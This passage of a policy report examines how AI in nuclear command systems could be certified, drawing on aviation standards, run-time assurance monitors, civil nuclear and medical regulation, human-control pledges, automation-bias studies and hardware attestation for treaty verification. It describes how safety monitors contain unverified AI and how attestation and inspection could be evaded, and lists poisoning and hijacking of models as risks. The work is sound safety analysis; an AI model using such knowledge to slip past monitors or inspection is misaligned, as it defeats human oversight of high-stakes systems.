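In the American system, several people are responsible for different risks and decisions, but none of them has to certify that a language model is fit to inform a nuclear decision. Under long-standing acquisition practice, a program manager can accept a low or medium safety risk, the executive above the manager accepts a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official accepts a high one. The authorising official accepts the cybersecurity risk. For an autonomous weapon, the three senior reviewers approve development and fielding, and a commander then decides whether to use it.

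The Pentagon's system-safety standard, Military Standard 882E, sets the depth of a software check by the severity of a possible accident and by how much control the software has. Software that only supplies information for an operator's decision therefore gets a less thorough check than software that controls equipment directly, even when a mistake could be catastrophic. This is sensible if the operator can check the information, but an officer with minutes to assess an attack may not be able to.

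In a passage on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, NSPM-11 says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable. The passage does not assign responsibility for a wrong warning.

A contractor's obligations depend mostly on its contract. The Pentagon's testers are supposed to help program managers write terms that provide access to training data, trained weights and training methods. A supplier building a classifier for the Space Force might agree to these terms, but a company selling the same language model to millions of customers has much more reason to refuse. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the government to turn NSPM-11's four pillars into contract requirements.

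Investigators also need to know that something went wrong. If a drone crashes or hits the wrong target, the service can investigate the damage. But a summary that leaves out one doubtful sensor reading may cause no visible harm, especially if the crisis passes. The AI manual requires testers to record unexpected outcomes only for the systems it covers, which do not include language models. The Senate's repository would help if it included such near misses and officers recognised and reported them.

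Responsibility is hardest to assign when a supplier changes a model. Suppose a company updates its language model overnight to make summaries shorter, and the new version omits warnings about unreliable sources. An officer relies on one of these summaries and tells a commander that an attack is more likely than it is.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define a material change, so the company might treat shorter summaries as routine maintenance, leaving the officer with no reason to know that anything had changed. If the company did seek approval, the official who granted it would share the responsibility, but might have seen only the company's own tests. The White House also directs agencies to end contracts with companies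 that repeatedly act against its policy, which penalizes repeated violations but doesn't settle who was at fault for one bad briefing.

A bit-for-bit comparison like the one in an NSCCA would show whether the model had changed, but only if the Pentagon held the weights. If the supplier runs the model, the Pentagon has to rely on the supplier to report any change.

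## How have aviation and other safety-critical industries approached learning systems?

Civil aviation regulators have certified flight software for decades. For several years they have also been working out how to certify neural networks, but the rules they have drafted so far exclude any learning system whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

### Tracing requirements under DO-178C

Most makers of civil aircraft follow DO-178C, a software standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first assign the software a level based on how much harm its failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Level C covers failures that would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety.

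Suppose a program must warn pilots who try to take off with the flaps in the wrong position. Engineers write the warning as a high-level requirement, then break it into low-level requirements precise enough to program from. They write the code and test it against both sets. The governing principle, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is that every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code. A line that traces to no requirement counts as a problem even if it looks harmless, because nobody can explain why it is there.

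The engineers also record which parts of the code their tests ran. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Code that the tests never run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be in the program.

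Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C doesn't require an estimate of how often the software will fail. Engineers estimate failure rates for hardware that wears out and rely on a rigorous process for software. The US Air Force uses much the same chain of traceability for nuclear software, and also checks it for sabotage.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) worked through the DO-178C objectives at Level C for a neural network that recognises the signs beside a runway. It treated the trained network as the low-level design, which satisfied the objective that such a design must exist. But it found it practically infeasible to identify anything in that design that went beyond the original requirements. It also replaced statement coverage, which reveals as little about this network as about the 64-unit navigation network, with test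 images that covered the requirements. The requirements can therefore be traced to tests, but not to any particular part of the network.

### Europe's aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faced this problem when companies sought to certify aircraft containing neural networks. In April 2022 it issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which required applicants to meet the objectives in its first guidance on machine learning. The agency listed guaranteeing the absence of "unintended function" among the unsolved difficulties. That guarantee is very close to the "nothing else" that an NSCCA has to show.

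Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's guidance turns this into a W by adding stages for data and training. Developers first show that the trained model does its job, then put it on the aircraft's computer and show that it still does. The second check matters because, as Szász and colleagues found, a proof about the mathematical model of a neural network may not hold for the software that runs it.

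EASA also expects developers to define the operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant for. For the sign classifier, these might be daylight, a minimum visibility and a maximum distance from the sign. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers must show that their data represent the domain, put a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do on new data, and show that the model behaves stably across the whole domain, including in rare cases. Testing alone can't show all this, so aviation researchers are interested in formal proof.

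EASA (2026) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A launch classifier that suggests which images an analyst should open first would be Level 1.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2 (NPA 2025-07), partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the trade blog 120magl, reports that the proposal excludes systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning in service, and AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check. According to the blog, a second proposal expected in 2026 would adapt the framework to areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

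In June 2026 EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of its guidance, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Europe therefore has detailed guidance and draft rules for learning systems in aircraft, but EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in September 2026.

### The draft industry standard

Developers also need an agreed way to meet such rules. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European partner, has been writing a standard for this since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept it as a means of complying with EASA's framework. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

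The committee's slides on its seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first edition limited to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers would enclose the trained model and its data processing in a defined unit, set requirements for performance and data quality, and treat the deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to a second edition, so the first would exclude commercial language models, which developers commonly train that way.

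For nuclear purposes, the draft's most important limit is that developers can't use it for a system that a hazard analysis puts above Level C. The committee explains this as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, so it may raise the limit later. For now, a launch classifier that informed a president would be far above the limit, because a false warning of nuclear attack could do much more harm than any aircraft accident. The draft also leaves out information security, which a nuclear certifier would have to cover.

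### Run-time assurance in flight

A designer who can't verify a neural network may still be able to limit the harm it does. In *run-time assurance*, a simple verified monitor overrides an unverified component that leaves safe limits. The fixed 500-metre limit on the navigation network was a very basic version of this.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, has the same structure. Nothing in it learns, and the unverified component is the pilot, who may black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

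1. The pilot flies the aircraft.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and calculates where a standard escape manoeuvre would take it.
3. The monitor compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path is clear, the pilot keeps control. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, a switch gives control to the autopilot.
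5. The autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and hands control back once the aircraft is safe.

A simplified calculation for flat ground gives the height at which the switch should act. Let $v$ be the aircraft's speed, $\gamma$ its dive angle, $t$ the delay before the pull-up takes effect, $r$ the radius of the pull-up and $b$ the safety margin. The autopilot has to take over at a height of

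$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + r(1-\cos\gamma) + b.$$

For a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second, with a one-second delay, a radius of about 1,020 metres and a 50-metre margin, this gives $100 + 137 + 50 = 287$ metres.

The monitor works the same way whatever causes the aircraft to dive. Engineers could replace the pilot with a neural network of any size, and the argument that the aircraft will miss the ground would be the same, as long as the network couldn't interfere with the monitor, the switch or their data. They would still have to verify those parts and the escape manoeuvre, but all of them are ordinary software. A similar approach could work for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose networks researchers trained to imitate a large table of advisories. Wherever a network's advice failed a check, the aircraft could use the table's entry instead.

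A monitor can also do harm by acting too often. If Auto GCAS interrupted ordinary low flying, pilots would switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding a collision. This order made sense because any pilot the system failed to save would have crashed without it too.

The Air Force's brief airworthiness guidance on learning algorithms, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), applies to all its aircraft, including nuclear bombers. The Air Force warns that neural networks and similar designs typically don't meet all of its usual expectations for verifying safety-critical software. Program offices may therefore need "specific architectures" and tailored standards, and the Air Force advises them to consult its engineers early. Run-time assurance is an obvious candidate for such an architecture, though the guidance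 doesn't prescribe it. Airworthiness review covers whether an aircraft is safe to fly, so a bomber could pass it and still fail nuclear certification.

### Why missile warning is different

Auto GCAS can measure the danger directly because its map includes the height of the ground. A monitor for the launch classifier would have to determine whether an attack was under way, which is the classifier's own task, and a simple verified program that could do this would make the classifier unnecessary.

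A monitor could still do some useful checks, such as rejecting data that showed signs of coming from an exercise, or holding back an alarm when the missile count kept changing without matching sensor data. These checks might have caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They would have helped much less in 1983, when a satellite detected real light that resembled missile plumes.

Launch warning also lacks a safe fallback. An F-16 with its wings level and its nose up is safer than one in a dive, whatever the pilot was trying to do. But when a monitor flags a launch classifier's output as unreliable, suppressing the alarm may hide a real attack, and passing it on may help start a war. The best option is probably to send the raw sensor data to the officers on duty and tell them that the classifier's output is in doubt. They would then have to interpret the data themselves, as they did before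 the classifier existed, but with less time. They may not know whether an attack is real until radar detects missiles or fails to detect them.

Whether waiting is safe depends more on nuclear strategy than on software. A government that had decided never to launch on warning alone could treat "wait for confirmation" as its fallback. Submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, so waiting would put land-based missiles at risk but not the whole force. The United States, however, keeps the option of launching while an attack is on its way, so a delay can also be dangerous. Changing that policy would do more to make run-time assurance workable here than improving the monitor would.

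### Civil nuclear power

In September 2024, the civil nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators state that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. When a failure would be serious, it matters whether people can check the AI's answer before acting on it. People have time to check the work of an AI tool that helps design a safety system, although a hidden error could still be dangerous. When an AI system controls or protects a reactor, a check may be possible in principle but take too long, so either the AI must work properly or something more robust must contain its failures.

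Nuclear warning software is better judged by whether a person can check its answer in time than by the Pentagon's system-safety standard, which allows less scrutiny of software that only informs a person. If officers can't check a launch classifier's answer in time, civil regulators would have reason to group it with reactor protection.

The regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this is too strong, because enough realistic trials can support a modest claim about how often a frozen classifier with a narrow job will fail. They argue more convincingly that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems, because the systems have too many internal states and may encounter data unlike their training data.

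They prefer to get safety from the design around the AI. Conventional equipment would limit the AI's inputs and outputs, and there would be several independent layers of protection so that safety never depended on just one. They also advise operators to use the simplest technology that can do a job, which will sometimes mean not using AI. They expect the use of AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would be very serious and conventional equipment couldn't prevent the consequences, and attack assessment meets both conditions.

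The regulators give an example of a low-risk use that turns out to be risky. An AI system analyzes maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown also stops the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to work more often than they should, even though the AI never interacts with the reactor directly. A model that recommended fewer inspections of NC3 equipment could cause trouble in the same indirect way, for instance if backup radios then failed more often when crews relied on them.

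In 2024 the regulators said that experience with AI in nuclear safety and security was limited and that much of the work was still at the research stage. Operators have begun by using AI for office work. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, adopted a generative AI tool in 2024 to search its technical documents, a much less safety-critical use than having a neural network decide when to shut down a reactor.

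### Agreeing on updates in advance

Aviation's draft rules mostly avoid the problem of how to update a learning system without fully recertifying it each time, but medical regulators have a method for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

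Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan would describe the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the program on scans from a new model of scanner. The plan would also explain how the company will collect the new data, how it will retrain and test the program, what results the new version must achieve, and how hospitals will receive that version. Finally, the company has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes. If it later wants the program to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application because that is a new use.

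The method works well for brain scans because doctors eventually learn which patients had strokes, so the company can build up new test cases with reliable answers. It also works well for a model that predicts when NC3 equipment will fail, since technicians can remove a part and examine it. It works only partly for a launch classifier, because testers could use peacetime data to count an update's false alarms but not the attacks it would miss.

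Change plans also require more trust in the developer than nuclear certification does. The FDA agrees to the tests in advance, but the company runs them and judges the results. For nuclear systems, an independent team would have to run the agreed tests on each new version, using data the developer had never seen. The Air Force could use such a plan for maintenance tools, but it would be hard to reconcile with the certification of each release of nuclear critical software.

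### Which methods suit which nuclear functions

The table gives the most useful methods for each function and the reason for choosing them.

| Nuclear function | Methods that carry over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation check inside a weapon | Run-time assurance around a frozen network | Ordinary code can measure the disagreement between two position sources, and refusing to arm is a safe state |
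| Choosing routes for a launch order | Run-time assurance, with every available route as the fallback | Commanders already send the order over several routes at once, so ignoring the AI's choice costs little |
| Predicting failures in NC3 equipment | EASA's demands on data and operating limits, a change plan, and a fixed minimum of inspections | Technicians can find out whether a prediction was right, and the minimum limits the harm from a bad one |
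| Writing nuclear software with AI | Tracing and code coverage as in DO-178C | The result is ordinary source code, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Detecting missile launches | EASA's demands on data and operating limits, and independent layers of protection as in nuclear power | Separate sensors can expose an error, but no monitor knows the truth in time and no fallback is clearly safe |
| Summarising intelligence or drafting options for a commander | The civil nuclear regulators' test of whether people can check the output in time | A paragraph has no measurable safe limit, so protection depends on someone comparing it with the original sources |

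## Do promises of human control close the gap?

Governments usually answer worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a human will stay in control. The promise can also become a reason not to certify the AI, by an argument with three steps:

1. A human makes every decision to use nuclear weapons.
2. AI in the process therefore only advises.
3. Advice cannot launch a weapon, so the AI that produces it needs no certification of nuclear strictness.

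Officials rarely state the argument in full, but the Air Force reasons similarly when it exempts aircraft mission planning software because the operator supplies human intent.

### The wording of the promises

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. The promise was probably never meant as an engineering requirement. Chris McGuire, a former official, suggested a statement of this kind at the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon officials found it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks it slipped into the review almost because they had more pressing problems.

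France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who was then in charge of arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, only the same sentence in both countries' accounts of the meeting.

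A month later, Congress put a policy statement into law as section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. The statement, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, says that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which include the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

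| Commitment | What humans must control | Force | AI uses it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Executive policy, which a president can change | Any use in which a human is also involved |
| French, British and US working paper, 2022 | The same actions, for each country's own decisions | Political statement, not a treaty | Any use in which a human is also involved |
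| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision itself | Matching statements after a meeting | Warning, attack assessment, planning, drafting options, routing orders |
| Section 1638, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a US law, with no test or penalty | Warning, attack assessment, planning, drafting options |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | Recommendation to states | Any use over which humans keep "control and oversight" |

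The most important difference is the word "informing". A promise about informing decisions also covers warning sensors and intelligence summaries, where the published certification rules are weakest. The Congressional Record (2024) for 23 July contains an amendment by Sen. Edward Markey and three colleagues that would have required a human in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions. The enacted text mentions only execution, but this doesn't prove that Congress rejected the broader promise, because it may never have voted on the amendment.

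But even the broader promise still allows AI in early warning. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the US position as a ban on AI in NC3, and expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. In section 1638, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, also says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning.

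The published texts of the 2022 pledges don't make clear whether a person must check everything an AI system contributes to a nuclear decision. On a looser reading, an officer who forwards an AI-written summary without reading the sources counts as "involved", and the government has kept its pledge.

### The United Nations vote and the meetings of 2026

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions on disarmament don't bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

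The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. All nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026).

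France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed the resolution but not human control. Their *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered after an earlier committee vote, criticised the text for not sufficiently reflecting the benefits of AI and repeated their 2022 pledge, including the word "informing". The Trump administration had thus kept the broader wording as of October 2025. Its later decision to rescind Biden's AI guidance, which contained a rule on nuclear decisions, makes it less clear which domestic rules US officials must now follow. The General Assembly took note of affirmations of human control by China, the United States, France and Britain, but of none by Russia.

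International meetings in 2026 added little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus, so it produced no agreed text on AI, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). At the February summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the closing principles, but the United States and China did not. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, which also reports the US view that the United Nations is the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence. At UN talks on autonomous weapons that ended in November, countries pledged to keep talking but did not commit to binding rules (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

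India was more forthcoming, and one of its delegates told a UN committee in October that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. This is close to the US–China wording and has the same limit. The launch clause in the Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 also has that limit.

The first step of the argument therefore describes the declared policy of several nuclear-armed states reasonably well. No government has publicly said that a machine should make the decision.

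### How people treat a machine's advice

The second step, that AI only advises, assumes that people weigh the advice and can reject it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. The UN General Assembly's resolution mentions automation bias as something that affects training data and algorithm design, but its effect on the people who receive the advice is a more serious problem for human control.

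In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Some students with the aid also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be reliable.

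In a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to trained officers.

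There is evidence from soldiers in combat, though not from an experiment. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, even though the batteries had a human in the loop. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the system's software.

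*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite tendency. In a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command, run for the US State Department, players discounted the AI tools' output and had more confidence in human sources. One exercise, held before most officials had used a language model, doesn't show how a warning crew would behave after years with a reliable tool. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that the distrust may fade, since automated systems are already common in intelligence and surveillance. They also ask whether more familiarity with AI would help policymakers judge it. But the aircraft study suggests that a short course might move officials from too little trust to too much.

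Either error weakens the human check. Take the earlier warning system, which raises about one false alarm every two years, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that an officer who examines the raw data rejects 99 false alarms in 100. A false report of an attack would get past both the machine and the officer about once in 190 years. If she instead accepts the machine's answer without looking in four cases out of ten, the share of false alarms that get through is

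$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.406,$$

or one false report about every five years. The same human is in the same chair, with the same authority to say no.

### In charge but unable to check

Even an unbiased officer needs time and information to check an AI tool's output. In the earlier calculation of testing costs, an expert took ten minutes to check one intelligence brief. If a submarine-launched missile leaves a president six minutes to choose among three options drafted by an AI tool, nobody will have time to check even one of them properly.

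In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States separately pledged to maintain "a deliberate process" that gives leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do. This pledge is arguably more useful than the one on human control, but while governments can choose to wait, they can't control how fast an enemy's missiles fly. Any time AI saves helps only if commanders use it to check the information they have.

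When AI filters the information a president receives, the effect is harder to notice than haste. Suppose a model condenses twelve sensor reports into one paragraph and leaves out the report from a radar that detected nothing. Every sentence in the paragraph may be accurate, and the president can question any of them, but he has no reason to ask about a report he has never heard of. His decision would still meet the US–China statement's requirement that a human make it and Congress's requirement that positive human actions carry it out. As Shanahan warned about intelligence tools, the president may not even know that AI was involved.

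Training and design can help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Warning crews could train the same way, with an aid that is sometimes wrong, as long as the exercise data stays out of the live system. (The false alarm of 1979 began with exercise data that didn't.)

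In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested different kinds of aid on eighteen people who matched weapons to targets in a simulated command post. When the aid was right most of the time, its occasional errors did more damage if it recommended decisions than if it only organised the information. The researchers concluded that designers who can't guarantee perfect recommendations should give users ways to inspect the raw data. On this evidence, a tool that ranks options for a commander is riskier than one that lines up the sensor reports side by side.

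These are small laboratory studies in which failures occur every few minutes or hours. A missile-warning officer may serve for years without seeing a serious failure, which probably reduces vigilance. It isn't safe to assume that a training course would restore the 99 per cent in the example.

Defenders of the third step can still fairly object that presidents have always relied on advisers who don't undergo an NSCCA, so it seems arbitrary to require certification for a machine's advice. But armed forces select, train and screen human advisers, and two advisers may disagree where copies of one model would not. Full nuclear-grade checking may still be too much for a tool that passes the civil nuclear regulators' test, because people can verify its answers in time. Where people can't, calling an AI's output advice doesn't make its errors less dangerous.

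### Could one state check another's promise?

Even if keeping the promises would be enough, a rival would also want to know whether the other side is keeping them. Treaty verification has solved hard problems of this kind before, for example under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

Inspectors could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one, without opening the missile. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through a missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the neutron-detection equipment caused little disruption to operations.

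The method worked because the banned feature had a physical effect that the owner couldn't easily hide or alter. The method also revealed little else, so the Soviet Union could accept it without exposing its warhead designs.

Software has no such effect. The navigation network's 513 weights fit in about two kilobytes of memory. A missile that carries them weighs the same, looks the same and emits the same neutrons as one that doesn't. Engineers could remove the network before an inspection and reload it in seconds afterwards. If the owner handed over the weights, the inspectors would still have difficulty working out what the network does, and they would learn how to fool it. For example, a rival given a country's launch classifier would learn which plumes it misses.

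A promise of human control is even harder to check, because it concerns a procedure. Inspectors might watch an officer read the sensor data and approve a warning during an exercise. But they couldn't tell whether the console has a setting that skips the approval, or whether the officer would look at the data in a real crisis.

Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may have changed before diplomats finish negotiating. The diplomatic setting has also worsened. New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

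### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some researchers hope to use *hardware attestation* to give inspectors an outward sign of which software a computer is running. A security chip in the computer holds a secret key. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software, signs it with the key and sends it to the inspector, who compares it with the fingerprint of the version both sides agreed on. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the inspector can tell whether the weights are the same without seeing them.

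*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines an ambitious design in which a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip would produce checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it.

States would first have to trust the design of any security chip, because the country that supplies it could build in a hidden weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency did this to two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither bloc could use a backdoor without the other's processor exposing it.

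They would also have to trust the factories. One of several proposed safeguards is to take apart and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a cheating state slips $n$ compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

For 1,000 devices the chance is 63 per cent. That is useful against a state that wants to train a huge model in secret, which takes very many chips. But a launch classifier might need ten, for which the chance is about 1 per cent. Oversight would also concentrate on the most powerful chips, and Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain available. The navigation network could run on almost any processor that has been used in a missile.

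Even with perfect chips, an attestation would prove only that some chip is running the agreed software, not that this chip is in the weapon. A state could keep the attested chip on a bench for inspectors to query and fly a different one. Or it could install the attested chip and wire a second processor next to it to do the actual computing. To rule this out, inspectors would have to open the missile or the command centre and trace the connections, and few states would let a rival do that. Tamper-evident seals could show that nobody has opened a box since the last visit, but inspectors would still have to look inside before it was sealed.

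A device that shuts itself down when it detects tampering also conflicts with the "always" side of always/never, because a shock or a power surge could shut it down by mistake just as a valid order arrives. No nuclear commander would want that risk in a launch system, especially from a part that an adversary helped to design. Attestation is more promising for data centres, and for a state that wants to check its own contractors.

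### Declarations, exchanges and norms

Without inspection, states are left with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact instead of agreed limits. Wehsener and colleagues sort the measures suggested in their study into four kinds: renouncing or limiting some uses of AI, agreeing on standards for safe and responsible use, educating officials, and improving crisis communications. They prefer these to a full arms control treaty for now, partly because states are still unsure how AI will benefit or harm them, and partly because it isn't clear whether a treaty should restrict the technology or its uses.

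A declaration of human control is easy to make and proves little. An exchange on testing practice could be more informative. American and Chinese officials might explain how they keep test data away from developers, or how often their crews train with an aid that fails, without revealing any model weights. Each side would learn something even from the other's vague answers. Neither side would discuss its worst test failures, however, because the other could use them to plan an attack. A crisis hotline works without either side knowing what software the other runs, and it could help in the case that matters most, when one side's warning system reports an attack that the other side knows it hasn't launched.

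The best reply to this scepticism is that pledges can work without inspection. According to McGuire, Pentagon officials in 2021 thought a commitment to human control was hardly worth writing down. Within five years, three allied governments had adopted one, China had accepted a version, Congress had put another into law, and India had endorsed the principle. A government that has made the commitment publicly would face some consequences if caught breaking it, and an officer who objects to an automated launch system can cite it. RSIS argues that the UN resolution, despite the opposition, created a platform for continuing talks, and the General Assembly did put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

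However, the most widespread norm only rules out letting a machine make the final decision, which hardly any government seems to want to do anyway. It doesn't influence how warning and advisory tools are designed, and it may even do harm if officials cite it as a reason to test those tools less.

A pledge shapes design only when someone turns it into a testable requirement. "Human control and involvement" in informing a decision could mean that officers always see which passages an AI system wrote, that they can open the raw sensor data in one step, and that crews regularly catch planted errors in the time a real warning would allow. The Pentagon's own testers could confirm all of this, though a foreign inspector couldn't, because they can enter the room, read the software and time the crew. The wording that the United States adopted in 2022 is already broad enough to justify sending them.

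## What would a credible framework for nuclear-relevant AI contain?

No government has published a framework for certifying AI in nuclear systems, but several writers have proposed parts of one. They agree that AI should be allowed to help maintain equipment but not to decide to launch a weapon. They differ over the functions in between, such as routing messages, interpreting warning data and advising commanders.

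### The main proposals

In a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, one of its policy fellows asks the US government to write a risk assessment framework. Officials would test for three dangers: models that confidently state falsehoods, people who trust them too much, and attackers who poison the training data or hijack a model in service. The tests would use data like what the system will handle, including secret data, and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The tests are sensible, but the memo sets no pass marks, so an official who found that a model invented a fact in one summary out of 200 wouldn't know whether to reject the model.

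Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers more usable criteria. Lin, a researcher at Stanford, reasons that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so it could turn up wherever nuclear forces use computers, and each use needs its own judgement. He considers a use less risky if:

1. mistakes cost little;
2. companies are developing something similar;
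3. people have time to review the output;
4. there is a clear right answer to compare it with;
5. the rest of the system can work without it;
6. something independent can limit the worst result.

Lin thinks these criteria have no common scale, so he advises policymakers to look at how many of them a use meets. This could mislead them, because a classifier that sent launch alerts straight to a president would arguably meet four of the six. Companies build image classifiers, testers could compare this classifier's answers with recorded launches, operators could unplug it, and other sensors might expose its errors. It would fail only on low stakes and time for review, which matter most here. A certifier should therefore look at the stakes first and use the other criteria to decide how much evidence to demand.

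Shanahan argues for the precautionary principle because errors can spread between connected systems and no simulation can reproduce all of nuclear command in a real crisis. He wants governments to study every AI system that could influence a nuclear decision, including those in conventional forces, and to restrict or prohibit AI where the combined effects are too dangerous. This would be an enormous job, because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, but it would cover the AI outside NC3 that a narrower framework would miss.

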